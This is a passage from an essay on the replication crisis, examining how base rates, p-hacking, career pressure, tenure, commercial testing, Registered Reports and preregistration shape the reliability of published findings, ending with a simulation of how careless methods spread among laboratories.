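| One honest test each | 64% | 44% |
| Researchers turn 10% of negative results into findings | 39% | 24% |
| Researchers turn 30% of negative results into findings | 22% | 15% |
| Five honest teams test each one, and any significant result counts | 33% | 30% |

With a power of 0.8, five honest teams whose negative results are ignored do more damage than p-hacking at the 10% level. The extra teams also cancel most of the benefit of higher power, because they have five chances to find a false effect as well as a true one.

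The "most" in Ioannidis's title depends on numbers he assumed. For a well-run randomised trial of a treatment with an even chance of working, he calculated that a positive finding would be true 85% of the time. For exploratory studies of disease in populations, with one true link for every ten false ones, the figure was about 20%, even when the studies were large.

In SCORE's fields, the figure seems to be better than his title implies. Van Aert and colleagues combined 211 pairs of original and replication studies, correcting for the originals having been chosen for significance. On average, they put the probability of no effect at 28%, of a small effect at 32%, and of a medium or large one at 40%. Around 40% of the replications were not significant, so a fair number of the failed replications probably tested real effects that the original study had exaggerated. The estimate assumes that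 both studies in a pair measured the same effect, which may not be true.

### Wrong guesses, small samples and different settings

In *Understanding the Replication Crisis as a Base Rate Fallacy*, the philosopher Bird (2021) argues that bad incentives and other common explanations get too much of the blame. In his view, a high rate of failed replications is consistent with high-quality science. Good hypotheses are hard to find, he says, especially in fields like biomedicine, where our knowledge of the underlying systems is incomplete. If most of the hypotheses tested are false, many significant results will be false positives, and people who are shocked by this have overlooked the low base rate of true hypotheses.

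In an extreme example from Ioannidis, a team tests 100,000 genetic variants, ten of which affect the risk of schizophrenia. A variant that barely passes the 0.05 threshold has roughly a 0.1% chance of being one of the ten, even with a power of 0.6 and no bias.

Charles Twardy, who led one of SCORE's forecasting teams, objected in *Misunderstanding the replication crisis* (2023) that Bird had restated the problem instead of solving it, though Twardy was going by the abstract alone. I think Bird is asking whether scientists did anything wrong, while Twardy is asking whether readers can trust what they read.

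Low base rates also fit poorly with the high share of significant results in journals. In the example with 1,000 hypotheses and a power of 0.8, honest testing gives 125 significant results and 875 negative ones. For significant results to make up about 90% of the published total, as they did in SCORE's papers, about 860 of the negative results would have to be missing from the literature. This count is rough because claims in the same paper are related, but low base rates can explain this literature only if someone also filtered or reworked the results.

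Low power should produce a different pattern. Luck inflates estimates most in small studies, so those estimates should shrink most. When SCORE's teams collected new data, the median correlation fell from 0.28 to 0.11. When they used existing datasets, which are often much larger, it fell only from 0.13 to 0.10. Political science fits this pattern less well. In the reanalysis by van Aert and colleagues, the field's median original study had 5,750 observations, too many for luck to matter much, yet the average correlation still fell from 0.29 to 0.18. A few small studies may account for that drop, or it may have a cause other than low power.

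One possible explanation for failed replications is that circumstances differ from one study to the next. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 experiment on American voters that used President Obama as a stimulus. A team repeating it today has to decide whether to keep Obama or replace him with the current president or the leader of the participants' own country, and the choice could change the result.

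SCORE did not measure how often this happens, but the reversals are a clue. If all 83 or so papers that failed to replicate had studied effects that don't exist, chance would have produced about two significant results in the opposite direction, but there were 16. Some effects may change direction between settings, though flaws in either study could also produce a reversal. However, Many Labs 2, a 2018 project that repeated 28 psychology findings in laboratories around the world, found that effects near zero overall mostly failed everywhere.

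SCORE's results are compatible with both p-hacking and publication bias, but they don't show how much either contributed. The evidence for these practices comes mainly from other studies, such as the bunched p-values that Brodeur and colleagues found in economics manuscripts that no editor had yet seen.

### Whether "crisis" is the right word

Daniele Fanelli, who had studied publication rates with Larivière, argued against the word "crisis" in a 2018 article, *Is science really facing a reproducibility crisis, and do we need it to?* He accepted that bias and misconduct exist, but thought the evidence did not show that they distort most of the literature or are getting worse. SCORE offers some support for his view that they are not getting worse, since replication rates did not change significantly with the year of publication. However, ten years is a short period for detecting a trend, and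 a replication rate of about half is hard to reconcile with a mostly reliable literature.

In *Is a 55% Replication Rate Too Low, Too High, or Just Right?*, Rubin asks what benchmark the replication rate should be judged against. Scientists could replicate nearly everything if they studied only what they already knew. Many findings from early exploration should fail to replicate, but few should fail in research that doctors or governments are about to use. Similarly, Bird suggests in *Failed replications only to be expected* that a failed replication may be due to bad luck rather than bad science.

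Tyner and colleagues agree that nobody knows the best replication rate, and say the problem is overconfidence. Rubin collected six studies in which people forecast replication rates. The forecasts averaged about 63% and the actual rates about 50%, and he doubts that a 13-point gap is a crisis. People can also tell weak findings from strong ones fairly well. SCORE's human forecasters were correct about three quarters of the time, though its automated systems were not consistently useful.

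The best reply to Rubin is that a finding can count as successfully replicated even when the real effect is much smaller than the published one. A school that adopts a programme because of a published correlation of 0.25 will be disappointed if the real one is 0.10.

### What the replication rate leaves open

Very different kinds of science can have the same replication rate. If half of a field's significant findings are true and replications detect all the true ones, about half of its findings will replicate. We can use Ioannidis's formula to find what base rate would produce this result.

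| Power | Negative results that researchers turn into findings | Base rate at which half of the findings are true |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | None | 6% |
| 0.35 | None | 12.5% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 22% |
| 0.35 | 20% | 33% |

In the top row, careful scientists use adequate samples to test hypotheses that are unlikely to be true. Scientists in the bottom row start with much more plausible hypotheses, but they run small studies and p-hack a fifth of their failures. Someone who knew only the replication rate could not tell these fields apart, and nobody has directly counted how many hypotheses scientists test or how many of them are true.

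Knowing the base rate of true hypotheses wouldn't settle how much incentives explain either. Journals favor surprising findings, and surprising hypotheses are more often wrong, so a low base rate may itself result from what journals reward. Small samples cost less and let a laboratory publish more, and the habit of using them could spread through hiring without anyone intending it. But a scientist with a permanent job and no interest in promotion might also test unlikely hypotheses, run small studies because money is short, and believe the first significant result.

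To isolate the effect of career pressure, researchers would need to compare replication rates between people who face different amounts of it. Tyner and colleagues did not try to explain why some findings replicated and others failed, and almost everyone in their sample published in journals that favoured significant results.

In the reproducibility study, Miske and colleagues found that papers were more reproducible in journals that required authors to share their data. Many journals have since tightened their requirements, and Saunders, in *Half the Building Is Still Standing (Or, On Nature's SocSci Replication Piece)*, cites a newer study led by Abel Brodeur in which 85% of economics and political science papers from 2022 and 2023 were reproducible. Those two fields already did better than the rest in SCORE, so the rules can't account for all of the improvement over 53.6%. Sharing data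 also makes errors easier to find, but it doesn't make false positives harder to publish.

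## Same proxy, different careers: tenure, career stage and commercial research

A professor with tenure has less reason to chase papers and significant results than a colleague still seeking it. If career pressure causes the failures described so far, they should ease after tenure. They should also look different in companies, where people run experiments without needing to publish them.

### Before and after tenure

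In *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2025), Giorgio Tripodi and colleagues followed more than 12,000 American professors in 15 disciplines. The professors' output rose in the years before tenure and typically peaked just before they got it. After tenure, output fell in five disciplines, including mathematics and sociology. In the other ten, including physics, it stayed near the peak, according to Physics World's *Tenured scientists in the US slow down and produce less impactful work*.

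Tripodi and colleagues compared professors who had been publishing for equally long but got tenure in different years. The timing of the change in their output varied with the year of tenure, so age alone doesn't explain it.

The fall in mathematics and sociology fits the multitask model, which predicts less counted work when the reward for it disappears. Tenure removes less of that reward in laboratory fields. A tenured chemist's job is safe, but the laboratory still needs grants, and its students need papers to get jobs. Tripodi suggested to Physics World that teams and steady funding may keep output high in these fields.

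About two thirds of professors also took up at least one new topic within five years of tenure, according to Kellogg Insight's *Is Tenure a Golden Age for Research?*, and their papers combined ideas in more unusual ways. Some of this may have come with experience, since novelty increases over the whole career.

In all 15 disciplines, professors published fewer "hits" (papers among the 5% most cited in their field and year) after tenure than before. But unusual work can take longer to attract citations, and Tripodi calls citations "an imperfect proxy" for quality. The decline could mean that tenured professors do worse research, or that they stop choosing topics because they are popular.

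Part of the decline may be regression to the mean. Universities tend to give tenure to professors who have recently published hits, and some of those hits were lucky.

Ageing could contribute too. Yu, Marschke and colleagues studied 5.6 million biomedical articles and found that the quality of scientists' work declines steadily over their careers. The decline is easy to miss because more able scientists keep publishing for longer. However, Tripodi and colleagues controlled for age when they found that professors typically publish their most-cited paper before tenure.

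Tenure seems to affect how much professors publish in some fields, and probably what they study. Counts of papers and citations don't measure whether the findings become more reliable, so we need to look at the results in the papers to find out.

### Tenured economists and significant results

In *Star Wars*, Brodeur, Lé and colleagues (2016) collected 50,000 test results from three leading economics journals. They found fewer p-values between 0.10 and 0.25, and more just below 0.05, than a smooth distribution would contain. The excess made up 10–20% of the barely significant results.

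They called this surplus inflation, attributed it to p-hacking, and compared it across kinds of papers and authors. An early abstract, which the economist Blattman quoted on his blog, reported that "papers published by tenured and older researchers are less prone to inflation". *Star Wars* (2013), a summary by IZA, the research institute that issued the working paper, also linked inflation to young researchers in tenure-track jobs, who will lose their posts if they don't get tenure.

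This is some of the most direct evidence that career pressure encourages p-hacking. The researchers were all economists publishing in the same three journals, where a significant result presumably improved the odds of acceptance about equally for tenured and untenured authors. But acceptance mattered more to the untenured authors.

But the gap may have other causes. Inflation was also lower in papers with theoretical models and in papers using randomised trials or laboratory experiments, and older economists may write different kinds of papers. They also have more practice in designing studies. And since many papers have several authors, a tenured professor's name may be on an analysis that a graduate student ran.

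Journals could also have produced some of the pattern. Roodman, Brodeur and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Corrigendum* that a simple preference for stronger results could create the surplus past the threshold, although the original article had argued that it could not.

Roodman and colleagues still think selection alone is unlikely to explain the surplus. Gorajek and Malin (2021), in *Comment on "Star Wars"*, had earlier tested the method's questionable assumptions against new data and supported the original conclusions. But if selection by journals can produce a surplus, the gap between tenured and untenured authors might partly reflect how editors treat established researchers. If editors published a famous professor's null result but rejected the same result from a newcomer, newcomers as a group would look more prone to inflation.

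Universities reward statistically significant results before anyone is up for tenure. *Job Market Stars* (Brodeur, Kattan and Musumeci, 2024) examined the papers that new economics PhDs send to potential employers. Among 150 empirical papers, marginally significant results were associated with better chances of an academic job. *The star problem*, from Georgetown University in Qatar, quotes Kattan as saying that the difference between p-values of 0.09 and 0.10 is "statistically almost meaningless" but seems to matter to hiring committees.

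A committee that hires this way selects on the proxy, whatever the candidates intended. Some of the people it hires will have p-hacked and some will have been lucky. If p-hacking were a fixed habit, there should be more of it among tenured economists than among beginners, because tenured economists have passed through more rounds of hiring and promotion. Brodeur, Lé and colleagues found less p-hacking among tenured economists, which suggests that people change their behaviour as their circumstances change. The comparison is loose, since the tenured economists were hired years earlier, perhaps by different standards.

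### Fanelli's tests of publication pressure

Daniele Fanelli's *Do Pressures to Publish Increase Scientists' Bias?* (2010) found that American papers were more likely to support their hypothesis if the corresponding author worked in a state that produced more papers per head. Fanelli took a high output of papers as a sign of competition, so the result supported the usual complaint about pressure to publish. But a state with better scientists might also produce more papers and more correct hypotheses.

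Five years later, a larger study suggested the opposite. Fanelli, Costas and Larivière (2015), in *Misconduct Policies, Academic Culture and Career Stage*, compared 611 papers retracted in 2010 and 2011 with 1,181 papers from the same journals and issues. Most retractions follow misconduct. The researchers also compared 2,226 corrected papers with others from the same journals and issues, since correcting an honest mistake usually shows some integrity. From each paper they picked one author, preferring anyone with several retractions.

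They measured pressure in two ways. The first was the author's country, which they classified by how it rewarded publication:

| What publications earn | Countries | Retractions |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for the author | China, South Korea, Turkey | More likely |
| Career advancement | Germany, Spain, United States | No more likely, possibly less |
| Funding for the institution | Australia, Belgium, Britain, Denmark, Italy, New Zealand, Norway | No more likely, possibly less |

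Some of these results depended on whether they chose the first or the last author when nobody on the paper had several retractions. The cash effect was significant only when they chose the last author.

The second measure was the author's own record. Fanelli and colleagues reasoned that if pressure to publish drives people to fraud, the most productive and most cited authors should have more retractions. But these authors were less likely to have written a retracted paper and more likely to have written a corrected one. The exceptions were a few people with many retractions, who tended to be very productive. Such cases attract a lot of publicity, which may be why so many people believe that pressure causes fraud.

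Retractions depend on somebody noticing a problem and a journal acting on it. Fanelli, Costas and colleagues (2018) avoided this in *Testing Hypotheses on Risk Factors for Scientific Misconduct via Matched-Control Analysis* by using papers that three of the researchers had checked by eye. Among 8,138 papers in *PLOS ONE* from 2013 and 2014, 346 contained improperly duplicated images. Of these, 83 used the same picture twice, probably by accident. In the other 263, someone had shifted, rotated, cut or retouched the copy, which is harder to do by mistake.

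For those 263 papers, the countries that paid cash again had a higher risk, and the countries that tied publications to careers or funding did not. The most productive authors had no higher risk overall, but in the English-speaking countries and western Europe alone, first authors who were productive, highly cited or early in their careers did. The researchers warned that the result for productive authors might be a false positive, because they had run so many analyses.

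The third outcome was exaggeration. A meta-analysis pools studies of the same question, so it can show which ones reported unusually large effects. If nine trials of a drug find a benefit of about 0.2 standard deviations and a tenth finds 0.5, the tenth probably overestimated it. *Meta-assessment of bias in science* (Fanelli, Costas and Ioannidis, 2017) applied this idea to more than 3,000 meta-analyses containing nearly 50,000 studies. Overall, researchers who published a lot were no more likely to exaggerate, but early-career researchers were more likely to, as were people working in small teams or with distant collaborators.

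### Did these studies measure pressure?

A scientist's output is a poor measure of the pressure that scientist feels. People who publish easily may have the least reason to cheat. Yet by Fanelli and colleagues' measure, the tenured head of a large laboratory who publishes 30 papers a year is under more pressure than an assistant professor who has two papers and comes up for tenure next year.

Country is also a crude measure. Every American author, with or without tenure, counts as working in a system that ties publications to careers. Italy is grouped with the countries that reward institutions, even in the study of papers from 2013 and 2014. By then, Italian scientists needed enough papers or citations to qualify for promotion, and many were citing themselves more.

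The groups also contain few countries, which differ in many other ways. China and South Korea paid cash for papers, but Fanelli and colleagues also describe both as having a hierarchical academic culture in which junior scientists rarely criticise their seniors. India paid no cash under this classification, yet Indian first authors had 4.8 times the odds of American ones of publishing a suspicious image, compared with 3.0 times for Chinese first authors. Incentives can't fully explain such differences.

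Fanelli and colleagues don't count cash bonuses as pressure, because nobody needs a bonus to keep a job. That is reasonable if the question is whether scientists are overworked or frightened. But their result on bonuses matters for deciding whether rewarding a measure is enough to cause problems. It suggests that attaching money to a proxy may encourage misconduct even where a career does not depend on it, although the researchers caution that bonuses may merely be more common in places with lower standards.

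Career stage is a closer measure of what people have at stake. Authors with shorter publication histories had more retractions and exaggerated more. The image study describes the risk for early-career authors as lower in one passage and higher in another. A young scientist may cheat because of a short contract, make mistakes because of poor training, or be easier to blame when a paper goes wrong. Fanelli and colleagues tested whether the link between output and retractions varied with career stage, and found no significant evidence that it did.

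Retractions and faked images are also weak evidence about the milder practices in earlier sections. Journals seldom retract a paper because its author tried six specifications, split a study in two or added a few self-citations. Pressure could encourage all of these without leading anyone to invent data. The meta-analysis study covers p-hacking, but it compares scientists with one another, so no single study will stand out if everyone in a field inflates effects by the same amount.

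Many scientists are sure that pressure contributes to misconduct. In *Assessing research misconduct in Iran*, 80.2% of the medical academics surveyed said that pressure for tenure strongly influences it. Such surveys record what people believe about their colleagues, and Fanelli's work is a good reason not to treat that belief as settled. It is a weaker reason to think the belief is false, because he and his colleagues measured pressure so roughly.

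### Stopping a website test early

Online retailers run many experiments. In an A/B test, a shop might show half its visitors a green "buy" button and the other half a blue one, then keep whichever sells more. The results usually stay inside the company, so no journal has to accept them.

Ron Berman and colleagues studied about 2,100 A/B tests in *p-Hacking and False Discovery in A/B Testing* (2018). The testing software let experimenters track the size and significance of an effect daily. More than half of them stopped a test when a positive result reached 90% confidence (a p-value of 0.10). Stopping when a result happens to look good makes chance differences look like real effects, as Simmons and colleagues showed for psychology.

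Most of the changes that these companies tested had no real effect, so about 33% of the significant results would have been false even without early stopping. Early stopping, a form of p-hacking, raised that to around 40% in the tests where it happened. The low base rate of real effects therefore accounted for more of the false results than p-hacking did.

An academic who p-hacks gets a publication, and the error mostly harms other people. A company that draws a false conclusion from its own test keeps a change that doesn't help, such as a blue button, and stops looking for a better one. The company as a whole therefore has a strong incentive to get accurate results.

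The person running the test may want something else. A marketing manager who reports a successful experiment might get praise or a bonus, and few bosses check a year later whether sales rose. Or the manager may have no ulterior motive and simply think a test is finished once the screen shows 90%, not knowing that looking every day changes what the number means. Berman and colleagues' data can't distinguish between these explanations.

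### Drug companies and the 5% threshold

In drug trials the reward is much larger. A new drug normally goes through small phase II trials, which look for signs that it works, and then large phase III trials, which regulators rely on to decide whether to approve it. A company that has spent years on a drug may earn a fortune if phase III succeeds and lose its investment if it fails.

Adda, Decker and Ottaviani (2020), in *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results*, analysed the p-values that sponsors had reported to ClinicalTrials.gov, the American public register. Unlike economics journals, the register showed no pile of results just past the 5% threshold. But in phase III trials by small companies, noticeably more results fell just on the significant side of the threshold than just on the other side.

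Phase III trials also had a larger share of significant results than phase II trials. Companies have more money at stake in phase III, so p-hacking is one possible explanation. Another is that companies drop weak drugs after phase II, which they have good reason to do. Suppose they test 100 drugs, of which 30 work, in trials with a power of 0.8 and a significance threshold of 0.05. In phase II, 24 of the working drugs and about 3.5 of the others pass, so 27.5% of the results are significant. If only the drugs that pass continue, about 70% of the phase III results will be significant, without any p-hacking.

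Adda and colleagues linked trials of the same drugs across the two phases to see how much of the increase came from this kind of selection. Medical Xpress (2020) gives the results:

| Sponsor | Significant phase III results predicted from selection | Actually reported |
|---|---|---|
| Large companies | 65% | 68% |
| Small companies | 57% | 76% |

Selection explains nearly all of the large companies' results. Small companies took more drugs with weak phase II results into phase III, so they should have had fewer successes than the large companies. But they reported more successes, and selection leaves 19 percentage points of their results unexplained.

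Some small companies may have withheld bad results. That would fit the distribution, which jumps at the threshold but has no pile of results just beyond it. Nudging near-misses across the threshold would have created a pile as well as a jump. The companies may also have had good reasons for believing in a drug that the phase II p-value didn't reflect.

A small company often depends on one or two drugs, and a failed trial can put it out of business, while a large one has other products to sell and a reputation with regulators to protect. If that is why their results differ, the pressure on a small drug company resembles the pressure on an untenured professor, with investors in place of a tenure committee. Its scientists' careers may also end with the company. This case and the website tests show that similar distortions can appear when nobody needs an academic publication, though the researchers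 in both still have personal stakes.

Large stakes don't always produce an excess of barely significant results. Drug companies have far more money riding on a p-value than economists do, yet the trial register shows less sign of such an excess than economics journals do. Marco Ottaviani credits registration, which he told Medical Xpress is "key for transparency". A company that has publicly named its main outcome can't easily replace it with a more favorable one later. In a follow-up study, *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials*, Decker and Ottaviani (2023) compared drug trials that sponsors had registered in advance with trials they had not, and found a significant jump at the 5% threshold in those without advance registration.

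## Same careers, different proxy: accepting studies before the results are known

Journals can change what they reward by accepting a study before anyone knows its results. Researchers still need publications for jobs and promotions, but a significant result no longer helps them get published. If career pressure alone filled journals with positive findings, these studies should report positive findings about as often as other studies do.

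### How a Registered Report works

A Registered Report is an article that a journal accepts before the results are known. *The past, present and future of Registered Reports* (Chambers and Tzavella, 2022) describes two stages of review. At Stage 1, researchers submit their question, hypotheses, methods and analysis plan, usually before collecting any data, so reviewers can still improve the design. If the editor approves the plan, the journal promises to publish the article whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the plan and interpret the results fairly.

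The authors then run the study and submit the results at Stage 2. Reviewers check that the authors did what they promised and that the evidence supports their conclusions. Reviewers can't reject the article because a hypothesis failed, or dispute the methods again. Authors may add analyses they thought of later if they label them as exploratory.

Suppose psychologists want to know whether a nap helps people remember a list of words. At Stage 1 they might promise to test 200 people, count the words each person recalls the next morning, and exclude anyone who slept for less than 20 minutes. Their study will still be published if naps make no difference, so they have little reason to try a 30-minute cutoff in search of an effect.

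A positive result may still bring other rewards, such as citations. Clinical trials with negative results get between a half and a tenth as many citations as trials with positive ones. Registered Reports don't seem to lose many citations this way, since an analysis of 70 of them found that they were cited about as often as comparable articles, or slightly more.

The format has attracted many researchers who still need to worry about their careers. Among 141 Stage 1 submissions to four journals, 77% had a PhD student or postdoctoral researcher as first author. At *Cortex*, one of the first journals to offer the format, early-career researchers led 78% of these submissions and 67% of a sample of ordinary articles.

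### Fewer confirmed hypotheses

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) checked whether a sample of psychology articles found support for their first hypothesis. Standard papers did so 96% of the time and Registered Reports 44% of the time, according to Syed and Frankenhuis (2025) in *Improving research on developmental psychopathology with Registered Reports*. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* gives the sample as 152 standard papers and 71 Registered Reports, so about six standard papers and 40 Registered Reports did not find support for their first hypothesis.

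Allen and Mehler did another count, of 296 hypotheses in 127 Registered Reports from several fields, and found that about 60% failed. The two samples overlap, so their count is only partly independent evidence.

Many Registered Reports repeat earlier studies, and scientists often repeat a study because they doubt its findings. That would lower the success rate even if the format had no effect. But Scheel and colleagues found a similar gap when they looked only at original research.

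Authors may also choose this format for new hypotheses that they doubt, since they will not lose the publication if the hypothesis fails. Journals sometimes encourage this. The *Journal of Consumer Research* (JCR, 2026) tells authors that the format is particularly useful for controversial questions.

Even if riskier hypotheses could explain the low success rate in Registered Reports, they wouldn't explain the 96% rate in standard papers. As with SCORE's papers, honest reporting would probably give a lower rate even if every hypothesis were true, because studies usually miss some real effects. This argument is rough, since some authors run several tests of a hypothesis and count it as supported if any of them succeeds.

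How much of the gap comes from riskier hypotheses depends on how many of the hypotheses in standard papers are true. Suppose 80% are, and the studies have a power of 0.8. Honest and complete reporting would then confirm:

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 65%

In that case, p-hacking and selective publication would account for the difference between 96% and 65%, and riskier hypotheses could account for the rest, from 65% down to 44%. If only half of the hypotheses in standard papers are true, honest reporting would confirm about 43%, so p-hacking and selective publication would account for the whole difference between 96% and 44%.

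Careful researchers may also prefer Registered Reports, and might have reported their failures anyway. Chambers and Tzavella suggest comparing the same authors' work in both formats, or running a randomised trial. Syed and Frankenhuis wrote in 2025 that the few studies so far had not ruled out riskier hypotheses or more diligent authors as explanations.

Still, researchers who wrote Registered Reports needed publications, and most of their first hypotheses failed. If some of them took bigger risks because publication was guaranteed, that too would be an effect of changing the reward.

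### Are the studies any better?

More negative results would be of little use if they came from dull or careless studies. Courtney Soderberg and colleagues asked 353 researchers to review 29 Registered Reports and 57 comparison papers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021). Half of the comparison papers had the same lead authors as the Registered Reports. The rest covered similar topics and appeared in the same journals at around the same time.

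Each reviewer read one Registered Report and one comparison paper, in random order. They scored eight qualities, such as the rigour of the methods and the importance of the question, before they saw the results. After reading the results, they scored seven more, then gave four overall ratings. Registered Reports had higher average scores on all 19 measures. The differences were large for rigour and overall quality, but the difference for novelty was so small that the comparison papers might have been slightly more novel.

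The blinding was only partial, so some reviewers may have recognised the Registered Reports. The researchers didn't assign studies to formats at random. Some of them also worked at the Center for Open Science, which promotes Registered Reports. Even if the Registered Reports were better, the new reward may not be the reason. Reviewers of a Registered Report can point out a flaw while the authors still have time to fix it, which would help even if journals went on preferring positive results.

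### Heart trials before and after registration

Researchers can also preregister a study by depositing its plan in a public registry before they know the results. No journal promises to publish a preregistered study, so a significant result is as valuable as before. Preregistration only makes it easier to notice when researchers changed their plans to get a significant result.

The best-known evidence comes from large trials of heart disease drugs and supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, found 55 such trials. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on their main outcome. Only two of the 25 published later (8%) did. The researchers running the trials had registered all of the later ones before publication and none of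 the earlier ones.

Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related outcome other than the main one they had registered. If researchers had been free to present those results as their main findings, the success rate might have been close to what it was before 2000.

Kaplan and Irvin checked some other explanations. The share of trials using a placebo hardly changed, so a shift towards testing drugs against effective treatments, which are harder to beat, is an unlikely explanation. Companies helped fund or supplied the drugs for nearly all of the later trials, which should have made positive results more likely.

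Their list of trials shows that the outcomes being measured also changed, which might explain some of the decline but can't explain most of it. About half of the earlier trials, but only four of the later ones, measured something like weight, blood pressure or the width of an artery, which a drug can improve without preventing any heart attacks. Among trials whose main outcome was illness or death, roughly seven of the 14 earlier ones and one of the 21 later ones showed a benefit.

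The main weakness is that registration and the date of publication coincide completely, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also have mattered. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left less for a new treatment to add, and the institute had become more involved in designing the trials. Australia's hospitals had a comparison group, but there was no group of similar unregistered trials to compare with these.

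The American registry opened in 2000, but 18 of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before then, so many of these researchers may have settled on a main outcome years before they registered it. Registration could still have stopped them from changing it, but some of the decline may have come from better planning unrelated to the registry.

### When a plan is detailed enough

Only some economists who register a trial attach a full analysis plan, so those who do can be compared with those who don't within a single period. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues made this comparison in *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (2024), using 314 articles on randomised trials. Researchers had registered 83 of these before the trials ended, and 44 of those registrations included a plan.

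They estimated how much more likely a significant result was to appear in print than one that was not significant:

| Trials | Times more likely |
|---|---|
| Not preregistered | 1.67 |
| All preregistered | 1.65 |
| Preregistered without a plan | 2.09 |
| Preregistered with a plan | 1.38 |

Trials with plans also had fewer results just past the 5% significance threshold than registered trials without plans, but did not differ clearly from unregistered trials. The plans may therefore look more effective than they are because registered trials without plans make a poor comparison group. Brodeur and colleagues did not include the comparison in their own preregistered plan and call it exploratory.

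A brief registration leaves plenty of room for p-hacking. An economist who registers "health outcomes" can later choose among heart attacks, hospital visits and days off sick. About a third of the estimates in the preregistered articles were for outcomes the registration had not described at all.

Researchers may register a study partly to make it look more credible. In *Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans in Experimental Economics*, Imai, Toussaert and colleagues (2025) surveyed 519 researchers, who trusted preregistered tests more but disagreed about how complete a plan should be. If a vague registration earns as much trust as a detailed one, researchers have little reason to add the detail. Brodeur and colleagues cite Goodhart's law and warn that plans might stop being associated with better research if journals made them compulsory.

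### Departures from the plan

A plan also does little good if authors can ignore it without anyone noticing. *A manifesto for reproducible science* (2017) cites a study in which only 13% of clinical trials reported exactly the outcomes they had registered. *The Uptake of Preregistration*, a 2026 paper on sports science, cites an analysis of 459 registered psychology studies. In 52% the authors left out a registered hypothesis, and in 57% they added an unregistered one. In sports science itself, more than two thirds of preregistered papers included hypotheses missing from the registration.

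Changing a plan can be sensible, for example when half the participants drop out or a measuring device proves faulty. But readers need to be told, and often they aren't. In *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* (2024), only four papers, or 28% of those checked, followed their plans or disclosed every departure. In an earlier study of papers in *Psychological Science*, the figure was 18%.

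Reviewers could compare the paper with the plan, but they seldom seem to. Among 201 preregistered articles in the PLOS journals, only 18% of reviewers or editors mentioned the registration in their reports. Registered Reports are stricter, because the same journal has already approved the plan. Authors can make only minor changes and need the editor's permission, according to *Practical routes to preregistration* (2025). Readers could not always check for changes, because in 2018 only half of 70 journals offering the format required authors to make the approved plan public. Chambers and Tzavella later found that 87% of 213 journals either required this or published the plan themselves.

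### What authors could still game

When acceptance no longer depends on the result, authors can get more publications by choosing easy questions. Some journals try to prevent this. *PLOS Biology* judges the question's importance at Stage 1, although this gives authors a reason to exaggerate that importance. *Cortex* considers only whether the question is scientifically valid, so a cheap and unambitious study has a better chance there.

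Authors can also slice a study before they run it. The researchers with the sleep course could submit separate plans for anxiety, mood and fatigue, and collect three promises of publication for one group of 200 people. A reviewer who saw all three plans would probably object, but the researchers could send them to different journals. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens. The months-long wait for Stage 1 approval should discourage it, though it also discourages honest researchers on short contracts.

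A guaranteed publication also weakens the incentive to run the study well. If the psychologists testing naps let people chat during the memory test, they will probably find no effect and publish anyway. Journals can guard against this by agreeing on quality checks at Stage 1. The psychologists might have to show that people remember more words after reading the list three times than after reading it once. If they can't, the test was too poor to reveal whether naps help. At three of the journals where Chambers handled Registered Reports, editors had not rejected any at Stage 2. This may be because the researchers had all done careful work or because editors are reluctant to break a promise.

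If the data already exist, a researcher could find a striking result first and submit the plan afterwards. The journal would have published a dull result too, but a striking one might still attract citations and press coverage. Syed and Frankenhuis recommend that authors describe what they already know about the data, which relies on their honesty. It is safer to test the hypothesis on a part of the data that nobody has examined.

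Registered Reports may themselves become a proxy. Britain's 2021 national research assessment, which helps divide public money among universities, listed them as a sign of rigour. A university that wants a higher score could encourage its staff to publish more of them, including easy studies that no one needed.

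## Selection without intent: a model in which nobody cheats

Nearly everyone in the cases so far had something to gain, from economists seeking tenure to companies with a drug to sell, so it is hard to tell what rewarding a measure would do without those motives. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, removed the motives by simulating honest laboratories that never try to publish more. Careless methods still took over, because careless laboratories published more and new laboratories copied them.

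They compare this to the evolution of giraffes. Necks grew longer without any giraffe having to stretch, because long-necked animals got more food and had more offspring.

### How the simulation works

The model has 100 laboratories, each with a power, W, which is the probability that it detects a true hypothesis. W is broader than statistical power because it covers the whole process from design to analysis. A laboratory with tiny samples can have a high W if it keeps analysing the data until it gets a positive result.

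Each laboratory also has an effort, e, between 1 and 100, which stands for how carefully it works. Careful work is slower, so the probability that a laboratory starts a study in a given time step is:

h = 1 − 0.2 × log₁₀(e)

One in ten of the hypotheses is true. When a laboratory tests a false one, the probability of a positive result is:

α = W ÷ (1 + (1 − W)e)

A laboratory can detect every true hypothesis by declaring all hypotheses true. Its power, W, is then 1, and so is its false positive rate, α, however high its effort. At any lower power, more effort reduces α. When W is 0.8, α is 0.8 ÷ 1.2, or 67%, at an effort of 1, and 0.8 ÷ 16, or 5%, at an effort of 75.

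Journals publish every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones. A laboratory's expected number of papers per time step is therefore:

h × (0.1 × W + 0.9 × α)

Each paper earns one point. After every time step, the simulation picks ten laboratories at random and closes the oldest. It then picks another ten and copies the one with the most points. The new laboratory inherits its parent's power and effort, occasionally with a small random change. No laboratory changes its methods during its lifetime, which averages about 100 time steps.

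The formulas give these results for a lifetime of 100 steps, with W at 0.8:

| Effort | False-positive rate | Studies | Papers | True papers | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 5% | 62.5 | 7.8 | 5.0 | 64% |
| 15 | 20% | 76.5 | 19.9 | 6.1 | 31% |
| 1 | 67% | 100 | 68.0 | 8.0 | 12% |

The most careless laboratory publishes almost nine times as many papers as the most careful one. It also makes a few more true discoveries, because it runs more studies and effort does not affect power in this model. But readers would have to pick out its eight true discoveries from among 60 false ones.

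### What evolves

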